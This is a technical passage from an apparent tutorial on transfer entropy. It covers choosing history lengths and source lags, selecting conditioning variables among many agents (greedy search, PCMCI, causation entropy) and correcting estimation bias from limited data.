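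The criterion needs no model of how the target works, and it can show that customary history lengths are much too short. Wollstadt and colleagues used it to choose 15 past values for the ferrets, considerably more than earlier anaesthesia studies had used. However, it tests only how well the past predicts the average next move. If an agent's past affects how erratic its next move will be but not the move's average, the prediction error will barely change and the criterion may leave out a history that matters. Averaging also makes little sense when the states are categories, such as "attack", "wait" and "retreat".

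Active information storage avoids both problems. It is the mutual information between the target's next state and its own history:

$$A_X(k) = I\big(X_{n+1};\, X_n^{(k)}\big)$$

Active information storage is the amount by which the target's own past reduces uncertainty about its next value. Its true value can only rise or stay level as the history length $k$ grows, so an analyst looks for the $k$ at which it stops rising. In the example, it rises from 0 to 0.531 bits and then stays there. The measure captures every kind of dependence, works for categorical data, and has the same unit as transfer entropy. But estimates from limited data tend to keep rising because longer histories add bias, so choosing the $k$ with the highest estimate is safe only after correcting for that bias.

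Both criteria usually pick a block of evenly spaced values. Non-uniform embedding picks individual past values instead. For an agent with two states whose next move depends on its moves 1 and 20 steps ago, a full block of 20 values has 1,048,576 possible combinations, while the two relevant values have four. Curtis and Bollt used software that starts with no past values, repeatedly adds the most informative one that passes a significance test, and then removes any that are no longer needed. It selects from the target's own past first, then from the other series, and each series can have different lags.

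This greedy search, covered in the next section, needs much less data when the relevant moments are far apart. However, it requires many significance tests and can miss two past values that are informative only together. The result also depends on the path the search takes. Curtis and Bollt found that a stricter significance threshold did not always return a subset of the lags found with a looser one.

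Active information storage is the natural choice for data with a few discrete states. The Ragwitz–Kantz criterion suits smooth measurements such as positions and headings, and non-uniform embedding is worth the added complexity when the target has a long rhythm or slow feedback. Under any of these criteria, a link that disappears when the analyst lengthens the target's history by a step or two was probably an artifact of under-embedding, meaning that the original history was too short.

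### The source's history

A source history that is too short is more likely to lead to missed influence than to false detections. Suppose the source is a fair coin and the target shows whether the source's last two flips differed. The transfer entropy is zero with a source history of 1, because neither flip alone helps predict the target, and 1 bit with a source history of 2.

Schreiber's preference for a single source value is therefore a reasonable starting point, but a poor basis for ruling out influence. But a longer source history makes the delay harder to identify. If the true delay is 5 steps and the source history has three values, the histories starting 3, 4 and 5 steps back all include the value from 5 steps back.

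### Scanning for the source lag

Schreiber's formula uses source values up to one step before the value to be predicted. An agent that takes ten steps to react needs a different lag, and Wibral and colleagues find it by trying each candidate $u$ in turn:

$$T_{Y \to X}(u) = I\big(X_{n+1};\, Y_{n+1-u}^{(l)} \mid X_n^{(k)}\big)$$

As the lag $u$ increases, the source's history moves further back in time, while the target's history stays immediately before the value to be predicted. Setting $u = 1$ gives Schreiber's definition. The estimated delay is the $u$ with the highest transfer entropy.

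Earlier versions of the scan, including one from members of the same group, moved both histories back together and conditioned on $X_{n+1-u}^{(k)}$. A small example shows what goes wrong. The source keeps its last value nine times in ten. The target copies the source's previous value one time in five and otherwise repeats its own, so the true delay is one step. With histories of one value each, the two formulas give:

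| Source lag | Both histories moved back, bits | Only the source moved back, bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.109 | 0.109 |
| 2 | 0.138 | 0.048 |
| 3 | 0.144 | 0.024 |
| 4 | 0.136 | 0.011 |

The older formula gives a lag of 3 because a slow target has three chances to copy a source that seldom changes, and all of that copying is attributed to the source's oldest value. Conditioning on the target's latest state ensures that only the newest contribution is counted.

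Wibral and colleagues proved that their version peaks at the true delay. Let $\delta$ be that delay. The target's next state depends directly on its own preceding state, $X_n$, and on the source state $Y_{n+1-\delta}$ (the history lengths are left out here for readability). For anyone who knows both, a source state at any other lag is irrelevant. An older one can affect the target only through these two, and a more recent one has not arrived yet. A basic theorem, the data processing inequality, says that a variable whose connection to an outcome runs entirely through another cannot be more informative about it. So

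$$I\big(X_{n+1};\, X_n,\, Y_{n+1-u}\big) \le I\big(X_{n+1};\, X_n,\, Y_{n+1-\delta}\big)$$

Subtracting the target's active information storage, $I(X_{n+1}; X_n)$, from both sides gives $T_{Y \to X}(u) \le T_{Y \to X}(\delta)$. The argument still holds if the target also influences the source, because the target's next state still depends on the same variables. It fails if an older target state replaces $X_n$, because the source can then affect $X_{n+1}$ through target states that the transfer entropy does not condition on.

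In simulations of two chaotic systems that influenced each other with delays of 45 and 75 samples, the scan returned 46 and 76. When the same lag was assumed for both directions, transfer entropy was larger in one direction at lags below about 65 and larger in the other at lags above that, so the choice of lag determined which system appeared to lead. Wollstadt and colleagues found that the direction with the larger transfer entropy also changed with the assumed lags in the ferret recordings. An analyst therefore needs to scan lags separately for each direction.

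For estimating the delay, the lag with the highest transfer entropy matters more than the range of lags at which it is significant. In another simulation with a true delay of 20 samples, transfer entropy was significant at every lag from 14 to 23. Significant influence at one assumed lag is therefore weak evidence that the true delay is close to that lag.

The theorem assumes that the analyst measures the systems without noise. Wibral and colleagues say that some peculiar kinds of noise provide counterexamples, though they do not expect to meet these in physical systems. When they added ordinary random noise with 1%, 2% and 9% of the signal's variance to the two chaotic systems, the estimates became somewhat less precise, but the error had no clear relation to the amount of noise. The proof also excludes indirect routes through a third agent, and it does not apply to systems so tightly synchronised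 that one determines the other.

It also covers only one delay in each direction. When the researchers simulated five delays, from 15 to 35 samples in steps of five, the scan had peaks near the first four but no clear peak for the fifth, probably because most of the information it carried had already reached the target through the shorter delays.

### Momentary information transfer

Bernd Pompe and Jakob Runge had proposed a rival measure in 2011. Momentary information transfer also conditions on the source's own state just before the value being tested:

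$$M_{Y \to X}(u) = I\big(X_{n+1};\, Y_{n+1-u} \mid X_n^{(k)},\, Y_{n-u}^{(l)}\big)$$

The aim is to find when the information first appeared in the source, by removing whatever the source was only carrying forward. Wibral and colleagues objected that the source may pass the information on at a later time. In their counterexample, the source holds two bits. The first is a new coin flip at each step, the second is a noisy copy of the first bit's previous value, and the target copies the second bit one step later. The true delay is one step, but the information first appeared in the source two steps before it reached the target.

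With a 5% error rate in the source's internal copy, transfer entropy is 1 bit at a lag of 1 and 0.714 bits at a lag of 2, so the scan correctly gives a lag of 1. Momentary information transfer is 0.286 bits at a lag of 1 and 0.714 bits at a lag of 2, so its maximum is at the wrong lag, as it is whenever the error rate is below about 11%.

Runge (2013), in *Comment on Wibral et al. (2013)*, originally published a proof that momentary information transfer also peaks at the true delay. Wibral and colleagues found an error in the proof, and Runge's corrected comment acknowledges it and explains why the peak can fall at another lag. If the source's memory reaches back one step, momentary information transfer at the true delay equals transfer entropy at that lag minus transfer entropy at the next longer one, here $1 - 0.714 = 0.286$. It behaves like the slope of transfer entropy across lags, which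 can be steepest away from the peak. For one-way influence with a single delay, Runge suggests using the lag at which momentary information transfer first becomes non-zero, which gives the right answer in this example.

Runge objects that the scan loses its guarantee when the source acts at two delays. In that case, the proof shows only that no single lag can give more information than the two true lags together. A lag that shares information with both might still give more than either one alone. Runge recommends first finding which past values have a direct link to the target, then measuring the strength of those links.

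The two sides also disagreed about a pair of chaotic equations. Pompe and Runge had found that transfer entropy picked the wrong lag, but they had converted the values to ranks. When Wibral and colleagues used the values themselves, transfer entropy was 2.123 bits at the correct lag and 0.826 bits at the other, so the conversion to ranks seems to have caused the error.

### Delay profiles and ATEMPO

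Another way to find the lag is to lengthen the source's history one value at a time and see how much each addition contributes. Andrews, Kontras and colleagues (2026), in *ATEMPO*, call the result a delay profile. Writing $T(k,l)$ for the transfer entropy with a target history of $k$ and a source history of $l$, the entry for lag $l$ is

$$\Delta_l = T(k,l) - T(k,l-1) = I\big(X_{n+1};\, Y_{n+1-l} \mid X_n^{(k)},\, Y_n^{(l-1)}\big)$$

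The entries of the delay profile are never negative, and they add up to the transfer entropy of the whole source history. The values from a scan of single lags need not add up to this total. For example, if the source's last two values are identical and carry 1 bit about the target, the scan gives 1 bit to each, and conditioning each value on the other gives zero to both. The delay profile gives 1 bit to the first lag and zero to the second.

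Computing a profile normally requires a separate estimate for every combination of history lengths. ATEMPO trains one neural network for all of them. The network learns to remove artificial noise from the target's next value using the past values of the source and target, while a mask hides random amounts of each. After training, the difference between the network's outputs with and without the source's past gives the transfer entropy for any combination. With up to six source values and three target values, one fit replaces 18. The errors of neighbouring estimates are also similar, so they partly cancel in the subtraction. Over repeated runs, the entries of the profile varied about a third as much as with a closely related method that fits each combination separately.

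On simulated data with known delays, ATEMPO ranked the true lag first 98% of the time, and the best rival did so 97% of the time. When the delay is constant, the case for ATEMPO therefore rests more on needing less computation than on accuracy. Its accuracy advantage was much larger in three simulated records of 8,000 steps where the delay switched from 2 to 5 halfway through. ATEMPO, which also takes the position in the record as an input, found the right lag in every window, even with windows of 125 steps, while the best method that had to be refitted in each window fell to 68%. When the delay drifted gradually, ATEMPO was right in six of eight windows, and a simple nearest-neighbour method was right in all eight.

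The profile has its own weakness, since it assigns information shared between lags to the shortest one. Suppose the source keeps its last value 95% of the time and the target copies it after two steps. The profile assigns 0.167 bits to a lag of 1 and only 0.120 to the true lag of 2. The single-lag scan gives 0.167 bits at lag 1 and 0.286 at lag 2, so it identifies the correct lag. Andrews and colleagues defend their ordering by arguing that influence moves forward in time, so information repeated at lags 1 and 2 originates at lag 1. But the value at lag 2 is the earlier of the two. Running the scan as well would be wise for slowly changing sources. ATEMPO also handles only one source and one target, so it can't condition on other agents.

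### Filtering and averaging

Researchers often smooth records before analysis, which can distort estimates of the lag or even the direction of influence. Suppose the log of the leader and follower records only how many times each chose 1 in each pair of steps. With histories of one value, the transfer entropy is 0.461 bits from leader to follower and 0.043 bits from follower to leader. The second value is a false influence. It arises because the leader's count doesn't show which way it switched in the middle of a pair, while the follower's count usually does because it runs one step behind. Including a second past value of the leader halves the false influence to 0.021 bits, but no history length removes it, because smoothing has destroyed information about the leader that the follower's record partly preserves.

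In Weber and colleagues' simulations, low-pass filters, which remove fast fluctuations, mainly caused real links to be missed. In one nonlinear network sampled 1,250 times a second, the share of direct links missed rose from under 1% to as much as 72% with a cut-off of 80 cycles per second. In the linear network, direct links were still detected. False links reached 26% in a third network, but they were about as common there without any filter. High-pass filters, which remove slow drifts, had no noticeable effect with cut-offs of 1 or 2 cycles per second.

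Low-pass filters also made delays look shorter. In the third network, where the true delays were 4 to 8 samples, the average error grew from 0.5 samples to 3.1 at the lowest cut-off. Wollstadt and colleagues found larger errors, up to 10 samples, with filters that keep only a narrow band of frequencies, although a broad filter preserved the simulated delay of 10 samples. Smoothing the tracked positions of animals or players is also low-pass filtering, so it is worth repeating the scan on the raw positions before interpreting a short delay as a fast reaction.

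### The lags of the other agents

Conditioning on another agent works only at the right lag. In the common-driver example, the false link from $A$ to $B$ disappeared only after conditioning on $D$'s value two steps before the predicted value of $B$. The transfer entropy from $D$ to $B$ is 1 bit at a lag of 2 and zero at the other lags, so a scan over lags finds the right one. This lag is the delay from the driver to the target, and it can differ for every agent in the group.

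If the delays are unknown, the cautious option is to condition on a block of past values that covers the longest plausible delay. With three other agents that have two states each, five past values per agent give 32,768 combinations, compared with eight for one well-chosen value per agent.

An estimate of total influence conditions only on values up to the time of the source value. Each step of the scan moves that time further back, so the conditioning set has to change with the source lag.

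## Choosing the conditioning set when there are many agents

In a group of 20 two-state agents where influence can take up to five steps to arrive, the relevant past has 100 binary variables, five for each agent. When testing one link, the safest choice in principle is to condition on all the other variables. But 100 binary variables have $2^{100}$ joint states, about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$, and a record of 10,000 steps can contain at most 10,000 of them. Nearly every joint state would appear once or never, which is too few times to estimate what usually follows it.

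Assuming that influence is linear makes the problem smaller, but irrelevant variables still hide true links. Runge, Nowack and colleagues (2017) showed this in *Detecting causal associations in large nonlinear time series datasets*, using 468 months of climate data. Temperatures in the tropical Pacific affect air temperatures in British Columbia, but not the other way round. Conditioning on the full past of both series gave a partial correlation (the correlation left after accounting for other variables) of 0.10 for this link. The researchers then added an artificial series that is driven by the Pacific but has no effect on British Columbia. The partial correlation fell only to 0.09, but the test detected the link in 53% of simulated versions, compared with 85% when the added series was unrelated to the Pacific. Adding six more irrelevant series lowered detection to 40%.

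Practical methods therefore look for the few past values that matter and condition only on those. They cannot try every set, because 100 variables have $2^{100}$ subsets. Wollstadt and colleagues note that the full search is NP-hard, meaning it is believed to have no fast general solution.

### Greedy selection in four stages

One shortcut is the kind of greedy search that Curtis and Bollt used, which adds the most informative past value at each step. According to *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* (2014), three research groups proposed versions of this in 2012. Novelli, Wollstadt and colleagues (2019), in *Large-scale directed network inference with multivariate transfer entropy and hierarchical statistical testing*, developed it into a four-stage procedure, available in the free Python toolkit IDTxl. For each target, the procedure is as follows:

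1. Select from the target's own past. Find the past value that gives the most information about the next state, and keep it if its contribution is significant. Repeat with the remaining values, conditioning on those already kept, until the largest contribution is no longer significant.
2. Select from the other agents' pasts in the same way, conditioning on everything kept so far.
3. Prune the source values. Recompute what each one contributes given all the others, and drop the smallest contributor if it is not significant. Repeat until the smallest is significant.
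4. Test the remaining source values together. If their collective transfer entropy is not significant, discard them all.

In the second stage, the score of a candidate past value $C$ is a conditional transfer entropy:

$$I\big(X_{n+1};\, C \mid S_X, S_Y\big)$$

$S_X$ is the set of values kept from the target's past, and $S_Y$ is the set kept from the other agents' pasts. The inferred network has an arrow from an agent to the target if at least one of that agent's past values survives all four stages. The significance tests (maximum-statistic tests in the first two stages) account for how often the largest of many values is high by chance.

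A small example shows why pruning matters. Two agents each flip a fair coin at every step, and the target reports both results two steps later without error. A bystander reports both results after one step, with a 10% chance of error on each coin, and has no influence on the target. The contributions, in bits, are:

| Step | Bystander | First coin | Second coin | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection, round 1 | 1.062 | 1 | 1 | Add the bystander |
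| Selection, round 2 | Selected | 0.469 | 0.469 | Add the first coin |
| Selection, round 3 | Selected | Selected | 0.469 | Add the second coin |
| Pruning | 0 | 0.469 | 0.469 | Remove the bystander |

The bystander enters the set first because a noisy observation of both coins is more informative than a perfect observation of one. Once both coins are in the set, the bystander adds no further information.

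This procedure greatly reduces the amount of computation. Suppose that, in the group of 20, one value from the target's own past and three from other agents matter. The procedure then needs about 390 calculations for that target, and the largest involves six binary variables, with 64 combinations. Most of the computing time goes to the significance tests, which usually repeat these calculations on hundreds of surrogates.

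### How well it recovers simulated networks

Novelli and colleagues tested the procedure on random networks of 10 to 100 agents, with an average of three inputs per agent and delays of one to five steps. Some networks were linear, and in others each agent followed a chaotic equation, the logistic map. The records had 100 to 10,000 steps. They measured precision (the share of inferred links that are real), recall (the share of real links that the procedure finds) and specificity (the share of absent links that it leaves out).

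With 10,000 steps, precision, specificity and recall all averaged over 98%, even in the largest networks. With 100 or 1,000 steps, precision and specificity still averaged over 98%, but recall fell, especially in large networks. A network of 100 agents has 9,900 possible links, of which about 300 were real in these tests. Precision is therefore the stricter measure, since 98% precision allows about six false links, while 98% specificity would allow about 192.

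Whether to loosen the significance threshold depends on the length of the record. Novelli and colleagues compared thresholds from 0.1% to 5%. With 100 steps, loosening the threshold lowered precision over five times as much as it raised recall. With 1,000 steps, it raised recall over five times as much as it lowered precision, and with 10,000 steps the threshold hardly mattered.

Analyzing nonlinear data takes a lot of computation. With 100 agents and 10,000 steps, a single target took up to 335 hours on one processor core, or 6.7 hours on a graphics processor. Analyses of different targets can run in parallel.

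The simulated networks also suited the method because the record included every agent, the rules never changed, each agent had few inputs, and random noise made purely joint effects unlikely. Novelli and colleagues also checked the method on real data. They combined brain scans from different people, whose brain activity should be independent, and the rate of false links matched the chosen threshold.

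### Optimal causation entropy

Sun and colleagues provide a theory for this kind of search. For a set of agents $K$, they define

$$C_{K \to X} = H(X_{n+1}) - H(X_{n+1} \mid K_n)$$

where $K_n$ is the present state of all the agents in $K$. The set may include the target, which has to earn its place like any other agent, whereas IDTxl always considers the target's past first. Adding agents can only raise $C_{K \to X}$ or leave it unchanged, and several sets may reach the maximum. The optimal causation entropy principle is the theorem that the target's direct causes are the smallest of these sets.

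In the coin example, with earlier states counted as extra variables, the maximum is 2 bits. The two coins reach it with or without the bystander. The bystander and one coin give only 1.531 bits.

The proof has two steps. First, if a set lacks a direct cause, adding that cause raises the value, so every set that reaches the maximum contains all the direct causes. This step needs the faithfulness assumption, introduced earlier, that each direct cause makes an observable difference. Second, if a set contains all the direct causes and some other agents, removing the others does not change the value, because their conditional transfer entropy is zero. That earlier result depends on the Markov assumptions that only the group's present state matters and that, within it, only the target's direct causes matter.

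The theorem alone doesn't provide a way to find the smallest set without trying every set. Sun and colleagues proved that two greedy stages are enough to find it. The discovery stage repeatedly adds the agent that contributes most, until no remaining agent contributes anything. The removal stage then drops any agent that contributes nothing given the rest. These correspond to the second and third stages in IDTxl. The proof depends on the removal stage, but in the researchers' simulations discovery was almost as accurate without it, so they reported results for discovery alone.

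Causation entropy produced few false links and missed few real ones in tests on linear Gaussian networks with an average of ten inputs per agent. On the same networks, conditional Granger causality, which conditions on every other agent, became less accurate as the number of agents grew. With 200 time steps, it was extremely inaccurate on networks of more than 200 agents. Pairwise transfer entropy found more and more false links as influence spread further through the network, even with 2,000 steps for 200 agents, because indirect influence became harder to tell from direct influence.

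The number of steps needed to find nearly all the links was about 300 regardless of the number of agents, but it grew in proportion to the average number of inputs per agent. This makes sense because the conditioning set only has to be about as large as the number of inputs. However, Sun and colleagues used an exact formula for Gaussian entropy, so agents with an unknown kind of behaviour would probably require more data.

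In long records, the share of absent links that the method wrongly reported as real settled at the significance threshold. A network of 200 agents with ten inputs each has about 2,000 real links and 38,000 absent ones, so a threshold of 1% gives about 380 false links. *CausationEntropy* (Slote, Fish and Bollt, 2026) describes a Python package for the method with a default threshold of 5%. If the rate of false links settles at the threshold there too, the same network would have about 1,900 false links, almost as many as real ones. A stricter threshold is advisable for large groups.

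### Starting from every candidate

Other methods start with all the past values and remove the irrelevant ones. The PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, first removes every candidate that has no association with the target. It then removes those that become independent of the target given one other candidate, then given two, and so on. In the coin example, it keeps the bystander when conditioning on either coin alone, which leaves 0.531 bits of information about the target, but removes it when conditioning on both. The drawback is the number of tests. With 100 candidates, checking just one of them against every pair of the others takes 4,851.

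PCMCI, which Runge and colleagues designed for time series, has two steps. The first is a shortened PC search that conditions only on the strongest remaining candidates, and uses a lenient threshold to avoid losing real causes. The second step returns to every candidate, including those already removed, and tests

$$I\big(X_{n+1};\, Y_{n+1-u} \mid P_X, P_Y\big)$$

$P_X$ is the set of past values selected for the target, excluding the one being tested, and $P_Y$ is the set selected for the source value $Y_{n+1-u}$. As in momentary information transfer, conditioning on $P_Y$ removes information that the source carried forward from earlier values, which helps when agents change slowly.

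In the climate example, PCMCI kept the detection rate above 80% even with all the irrelevant series included. Those extra series contained three equally strong links, each between series with higher autocorrelation (similarity between a series and its own recent past) than the last. Conditioning on everything gave partial correlations of 0.15, 0.13 and 0.11 for the three links, while PCMCI gave about 0.14 for each.

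Runge and colleagues also simulated linear networks with 150 time steps and five lags. Tests that conditioned on all past values detected about 80% of links among 5 series and 40% among 20. They stopped working above 30 series, where there were more past values than time steps. PCMCI still detected most links among 100 series. The ordinary PC algorithm had a false-link rate of up to 25% for some strongly autocorrelated pairs, although the significance threshold was 5%.

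### Dense groups, short records and slow agents

*Causal network discovery by iterative conditioning* (Hlinka and Kořenek, 2018) compares four methods: the algorithm of Sun and colleagues, PCMCI, an earlier algorithm by Runge, and a greedy method called PMIME. Most were almost equally accurate, but their computing times differed greatly with the size and density of the network. The choice of method therefore depends mainly on the group of agents and the recorded data.

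In a dense group, where each agent has many inputs, the ordinary PC algorithm is a poor choice because it may have to test a huge number of combinations. Greedy selection and PCMCI are more practical. All three methods still need more data in a dense group, because a target with 15 direct causes requires a conditioning set of about 15 variables. Sun and colleagues suggested using PC for the removal stage when an agent has many inputs, but had not tested this.

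For short records, it may be better to assume linear influence and a sparse network. Aste and Di Matteo (2017), in *Sparse Causality Network Retrieval from Short Time Series*, simulated 100 linear series with about 100 links. Their sparse method, LoGo, keeps only the strongest correlations and builds a model from small overlapping groups of variables. They compared it with ridge regression, which shrinks weak relationships but keeps them all. Each cell gives the percentage of real links found, followed by the number of false links per 100 real ones:

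| Time steps | Ridge, conditioning on all | LoGo, conditioning on all | Ridge, pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 / 0 | 37 / 1 | 51 / 85 |
| 200 | 23 / 0 | 61 / 6 | 65 / 93 |
| 1,000 | 76 / 65 | 75 / 15 | 78 / 120 |
| 20,000 | 93 / 106 | 90 / 34 | 92 / 173 |

With 50 steps, pairwise analysis found the most real links, but most of the links it reported were false. LoGo reported fewer links, nearly all of them real. These results cover only linear data.

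When a record is too short for any conditioning, Wollstadt and colleagues offer a less demanding option. Their algorithm searches a pairwise network for links whose delay matches the total delay along another route between the same two agents, as in the turtle's brain. The analyst can then remove these suspect links or test them individually. This works best when delays vary, because if every agent reacts after one or two steps, many routes will match by coincidence.

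PCMCI is the best-supported choice for slow, strongly autocorrelated agents. *Discovering contemporaneous and lagged causal relations in autocorrelated nonlinear time series datasets* (Runge, 2020) extended it to links within a single time step, which makes it useful for agents that react faster than the recording interval.

Recent benchmarks do little to settle the choice between PCMCI and greedy transfer entropy. *Composable Causality* (2026) tests eight methods, including PCMCI and Granger causality, but none based on transfer entropy. It tests one nonlinear version of PCMCI on only four variables because larger groups exceeded the computing budget. The review *One Thing Leads to Another* (2026) lists both transfer entropy and PCMCI as assuming causal sufficiency, so neither solves the problem of unrecorded drivers.

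### Sources that are informative only together

Greedy selection can fail when two sources are informative only together. In the exclusive-or example, the target shows whether two fair coins differ, so the coins together determine the target but neither gives any information alone. The search therefore stops in its first round with nothing selected. PC and PCMCI start from every candidate but also miss both coins, because they first remove candidates that have no association with the target on their own. PCMCI's second step tests each coin again, but without the other coin in the conditioning set. Conditioning on all the other candidates would find both links.

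Sun and colleagues exclude such cases with the faithfulness assumption, and argue that they are rare because they require probabilities of exactly one half. But probabilities close to one half can also cause problems. If each coin lands heads 55% of the time, one coin alone gives 0.007 bits and the two together give almost 1 bit. The theorem then applies, but with a few hundred steps and dozens of candidates, a search would probably stop before finding either coin.

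It is less clear how often this happens in practice. In *A Rigorous Information-Theoretic Definition of Redundancy and Relevancy in Feature Selection* (2021), researchers expected simple one-at-a-time selection to miss certain variables because their information was thought to be synergistic, but the results partly contradicted this.

The missing partner can also be the target's own past. Suppose the source is a fair coin, and the target switches state after heads and keeps its state after tails. The target's last state alone gives no information about its next one, so the first stage of greedy selection would leave it out. Without it, the source gives no information either, and the search misses a link for which ordinary transfer entropy is 1 bit. Always including the target's latest state in the conditioning set, even if it is not significant, prevents this.

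One fix, used in *Expanding the Transfer Entropy to Identify Information Subgraphs in Complex Systems* (2012), is to start with two variables that have a joint effect on the target, then add others greedily. *Disentangling high order effects in the transfer entropy* (2024) instead takes one source and searches for the other agents whose inclusion in the conditioning set most increases its transfer entropy. This would find the exclusive-or pair, because the search tries conditioning on the second coin even though the first coin alone gives no information about the target.

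Both repairs take more computing time, and the additional tests require stricter thresholds. With 20 agents and five lags, each target has 95 source values, which form 4,465 pairs. Three source values can also be informative only as a trio, and there are 138,415 possible trios. *Higher order definition of causality by optimally conditioned transfer entropy* (2024) points to a search algorithm that is more robust to such cases but slower. If an analyst already suspects that two particular agents act jointly, computing the collective transfer entropy for that pair directly takes much less time.

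## Estimating the value from limited data

The worked examples so far used true probabilities, but real data provide only counts or measurements. Transfer entropy computed from counts is almost always above zero, even between agents that have never interacted.

Suppose two unrelated agents each flip a fair coin at every one of 4,000 steps. If an analyst uses one past value from each agent, the four combinations of the source's last flip and the target's last flip each occur about 1,000 times. The target's next flip has a 50% chance of being heads after every combination, but the observed share over 1,000 flips typically misses 50% by about 1.6 percentage points. If the analyst treats the observed shares as probabilities, the source's past will seem to improve the forecast slightly. Averaging over repeated experiments doesn't remove this error, because a chance deviation in either direction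 raises the transfer entropy estimate.

### How large the bias is

An entropy computed from counts is too low by about $(M-1)/(2T)$ nats on average, where $M$ is the number of possible values and $T$ is the number of samples. Transfer entropy adds two such entropies and subtracts two others, and the one with the most possible values is subtracted. Kirkley (2025), in *Transfer entropy for finite data*, adds up the four errors for unrelated series in which every combination is equally likely. With other agents in the conditioning set, the same sum gives, in bits,

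$$\text{bias} \approx \frac{(b_X - 1)(b_Y - 1)\,b_Z}{2T\ln 2}$$

Here $b_X$ is the number of target states, $b_Y$ is the number of possible source histories, and $b_Z$ is the number of possible joint values of the conditioning variables, including the target's own history.

For the two coin-flippers, the bias is $1 \times 1 \times 2 / (8{,}000 \ln 2)$, or about 0.0004 bits, which is harmless. If we add a third coin-flipper to the conditioning set and take five past values from each agent, there are 32 source histories and 1,024 conditioning states. The formula then gives a bias of $31 \times 1{,}024 / (8{,}000 \ln 2) = 5.7$ bits. A two-state target cannot have a transfer entropy above 1 bit, so an estimate made with these settings is meaningless.

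The table shows how quickly this happens. All three agents flip independent fair coins for 4,000 steps, so the true value is always zero. The last two columns give the average estimate from counting, before and after a standard correction.

| Past values from each agent | Samples per combination of histories | Bias formula, bits | Counting, bits | With Miller–Madow correction, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
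| 1 | 500 | 0.0007 | 0.0007 | 0 |
| 2 | 63 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0 |
| 3 | 7.8 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 5.7 | 0.72 | 0.83 |

The formula is accurate when each combination occurs many times, but becomes inaccurate when most occur once or never. With five past values, about 89% of steps have a combination of histories that appears nowhere else in the record. Each of these combinations has only one recorded outcome, so it seems to determine the target's next state perfectly. The resulting estimate of 0.72 bits would look like a strong link. Reducing the bias to 0.01 bits with five past values would take about 2.3 million steps.

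### Counting

The counting estimator, also called the plug-in estimator, substitutes observed frequencies for the probabilities in the definition. The Miller–Madow correction adds $(M-1)/(2T \ln 2)$ bits to each of the four entropies, where $M$ is now the number of values that actually occurred. *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* applies the corrected estimator to the choices of learning programs.

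As the table shows, the correction works well with one or two past values per agent but makes the estimate worse with five. With five past values, nearly every observed combination of histories occurs only once, with one next state, so including the next state barely increases the number of distinct combinations. The corrections to the two largest entropies therefore almost cancel, and the corrections to the other two raise the estimate.

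Estimating transfer entropy by counting assumes that each variable has a few discrete states and that the agents' rules stay the same throughout the record. If behaviour changes over time, an ensemble estimator can compare the same moment across many repeated runs instead of pooling different moments from one run. The estimate may be unreliable if there are fewer than about ten samples per combination of histories, or if it rises with every added past value.

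Analysts can also bin continuous data and then count it, but the bias grows quickly with the number of bins. With ten bins, 4,000 samples and one past value from each agent, the bias is already 0.15 bits.

### Reduced transfer entropy

Kirkley's remedy for short discrete records includes the cost of describing the counts. Suppose a sender wants to transmit the target's next states to someone who already knows the histories. The sender first transmits a table of how often each next state followed each history, then specifies which of the sequences that fit the table actually occurred. In bits per step, the total cost is

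$$H_C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_h \left[\log_2 \binom{n_h + b_X - 1}{b_X - 1} + \log_2 \frac{n_h!}{\prod_x n_{x,h}!}\right]$$

where $n_h$ is how often history $h$ occurred and $n_{x,h}$ is how often state $x$ followed it. The first term pays for the table and the second for the sequence. Reduced transfer entropy is the cost using the target's history alone minus the cost using both histories. It is negative when the source's past costs more to use than it saves, and Kirkley treats any positive value as evidence of a link, with no significance threshold to choose.

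For the two coin-flippers, adding the source's last flip doubles the table from two rows to four, and the reduced value averages about −0.0017 bits. A real influence would need to provide roughly 0.0017 bits per step to make the reduced value positive.

Kirkley's simulations measured ordinary transfer entropy between unrelated two-state series, using three past values of each. The source series appeared to reduce the remaining uncertainty about the target by about 35% at 100 steps and 5% at 1,000. The bias formula predicts about 40% and 4%. With 25 states per series, the false reduction was still 20–25% at 10,000 steps. The reduced measure removed this bias.

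Kirkley also analysed hourly air-quality categories from 18 stations in Hong Kong during April 2025. Ordinary transfer entropy gave 93 links at a 5% significance threshold, or 32 after a correction for testing many pairs. The reduced measure gave 20, of which 15 were among the 32. The reduced measure is therefore more conservative here, but nobody knows the true network, so we can't tell whether it is more accurate. Kirkley defines the reduced measure for one source and one target, without conditioning on other agents.

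### The Gaussian estimator

The Gaussian estimator fits the two linear regressions of Granger causality and takes half the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of their error variances. It needs far less data than counting because it estimates one coefficient per past value instead of one probability per combination of values. With $p$ past values of the source, its bias is about $p/(2T\ln 2)$ bits, and adding variables to the conditioning set hardly changes it. Five past values and 4,000 samples give a bias of 0.0009 bits, compared with 5.7 bits from the formula for counting.

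This estimate assumes that influence is linear and that the variables are jointly Gaussian. Suppose an animal speeds up whenever its neighbour turns sharply, whether left or right. If left and right turns are equally common, the neighbour's turning angle has no correlation with the animal's speed, and the estimate will be close to zero no matter how long the record is. Plotting the regression errors against the past values can reveal this, because the errors will still follow a pattern. If the estimate depends on a handful of extreme values, that is another sign that the assumptions may not hold.

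### Nearest neighbours

The usual choice for continuous, nonlinear data comes from a method for mutual information that Alexander Kraskov, Harald Stögbauer and Peter Grassberger published in 2004, known as KSG. Stefan Frenzel and Bernd Pompe extended the approach to conditional mutual information. To estimate a transfer entropy:

1. Turn each time step into a point with three parts: the target's next state $x$, the source's history $y$ and the conditioning values $z$.
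2. For each point, find the distance to its $K$th nearest neighbour, often the fourth. The distance between two points is their largest difference in any coordinate.
3. Count the other points that lie closer than this distance when only $x$ and $z$ are compared ($n_{xz}$), when only $y$ and $z$ are compared ($n_{yz}$), and when only $z$ is compared ($n_z$).
4. Average over all points:

$$\hat{T}_{Y \to X} = \psi(K) + \big\langle \psi(n_z + 1) - \psi(n_{xz} + 1) - \psi(n_{yz} + 1) \big\rangle$$

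The digamma function, $\psi$, is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers, so the result is in nats. Suppose one point has $K = 4$, $n_z = 99$, $n_{xz} = 19$ and $n_{yz} = 9$. Among moments with a similar conditioning past, a similar next state followed about 20% of the time. When the source's history was also similar, it followed about 40% of the time. This doubling would contribute 1 bit if the shares were exact, but the point contributes 0.634 nats, or 0.91 bits.

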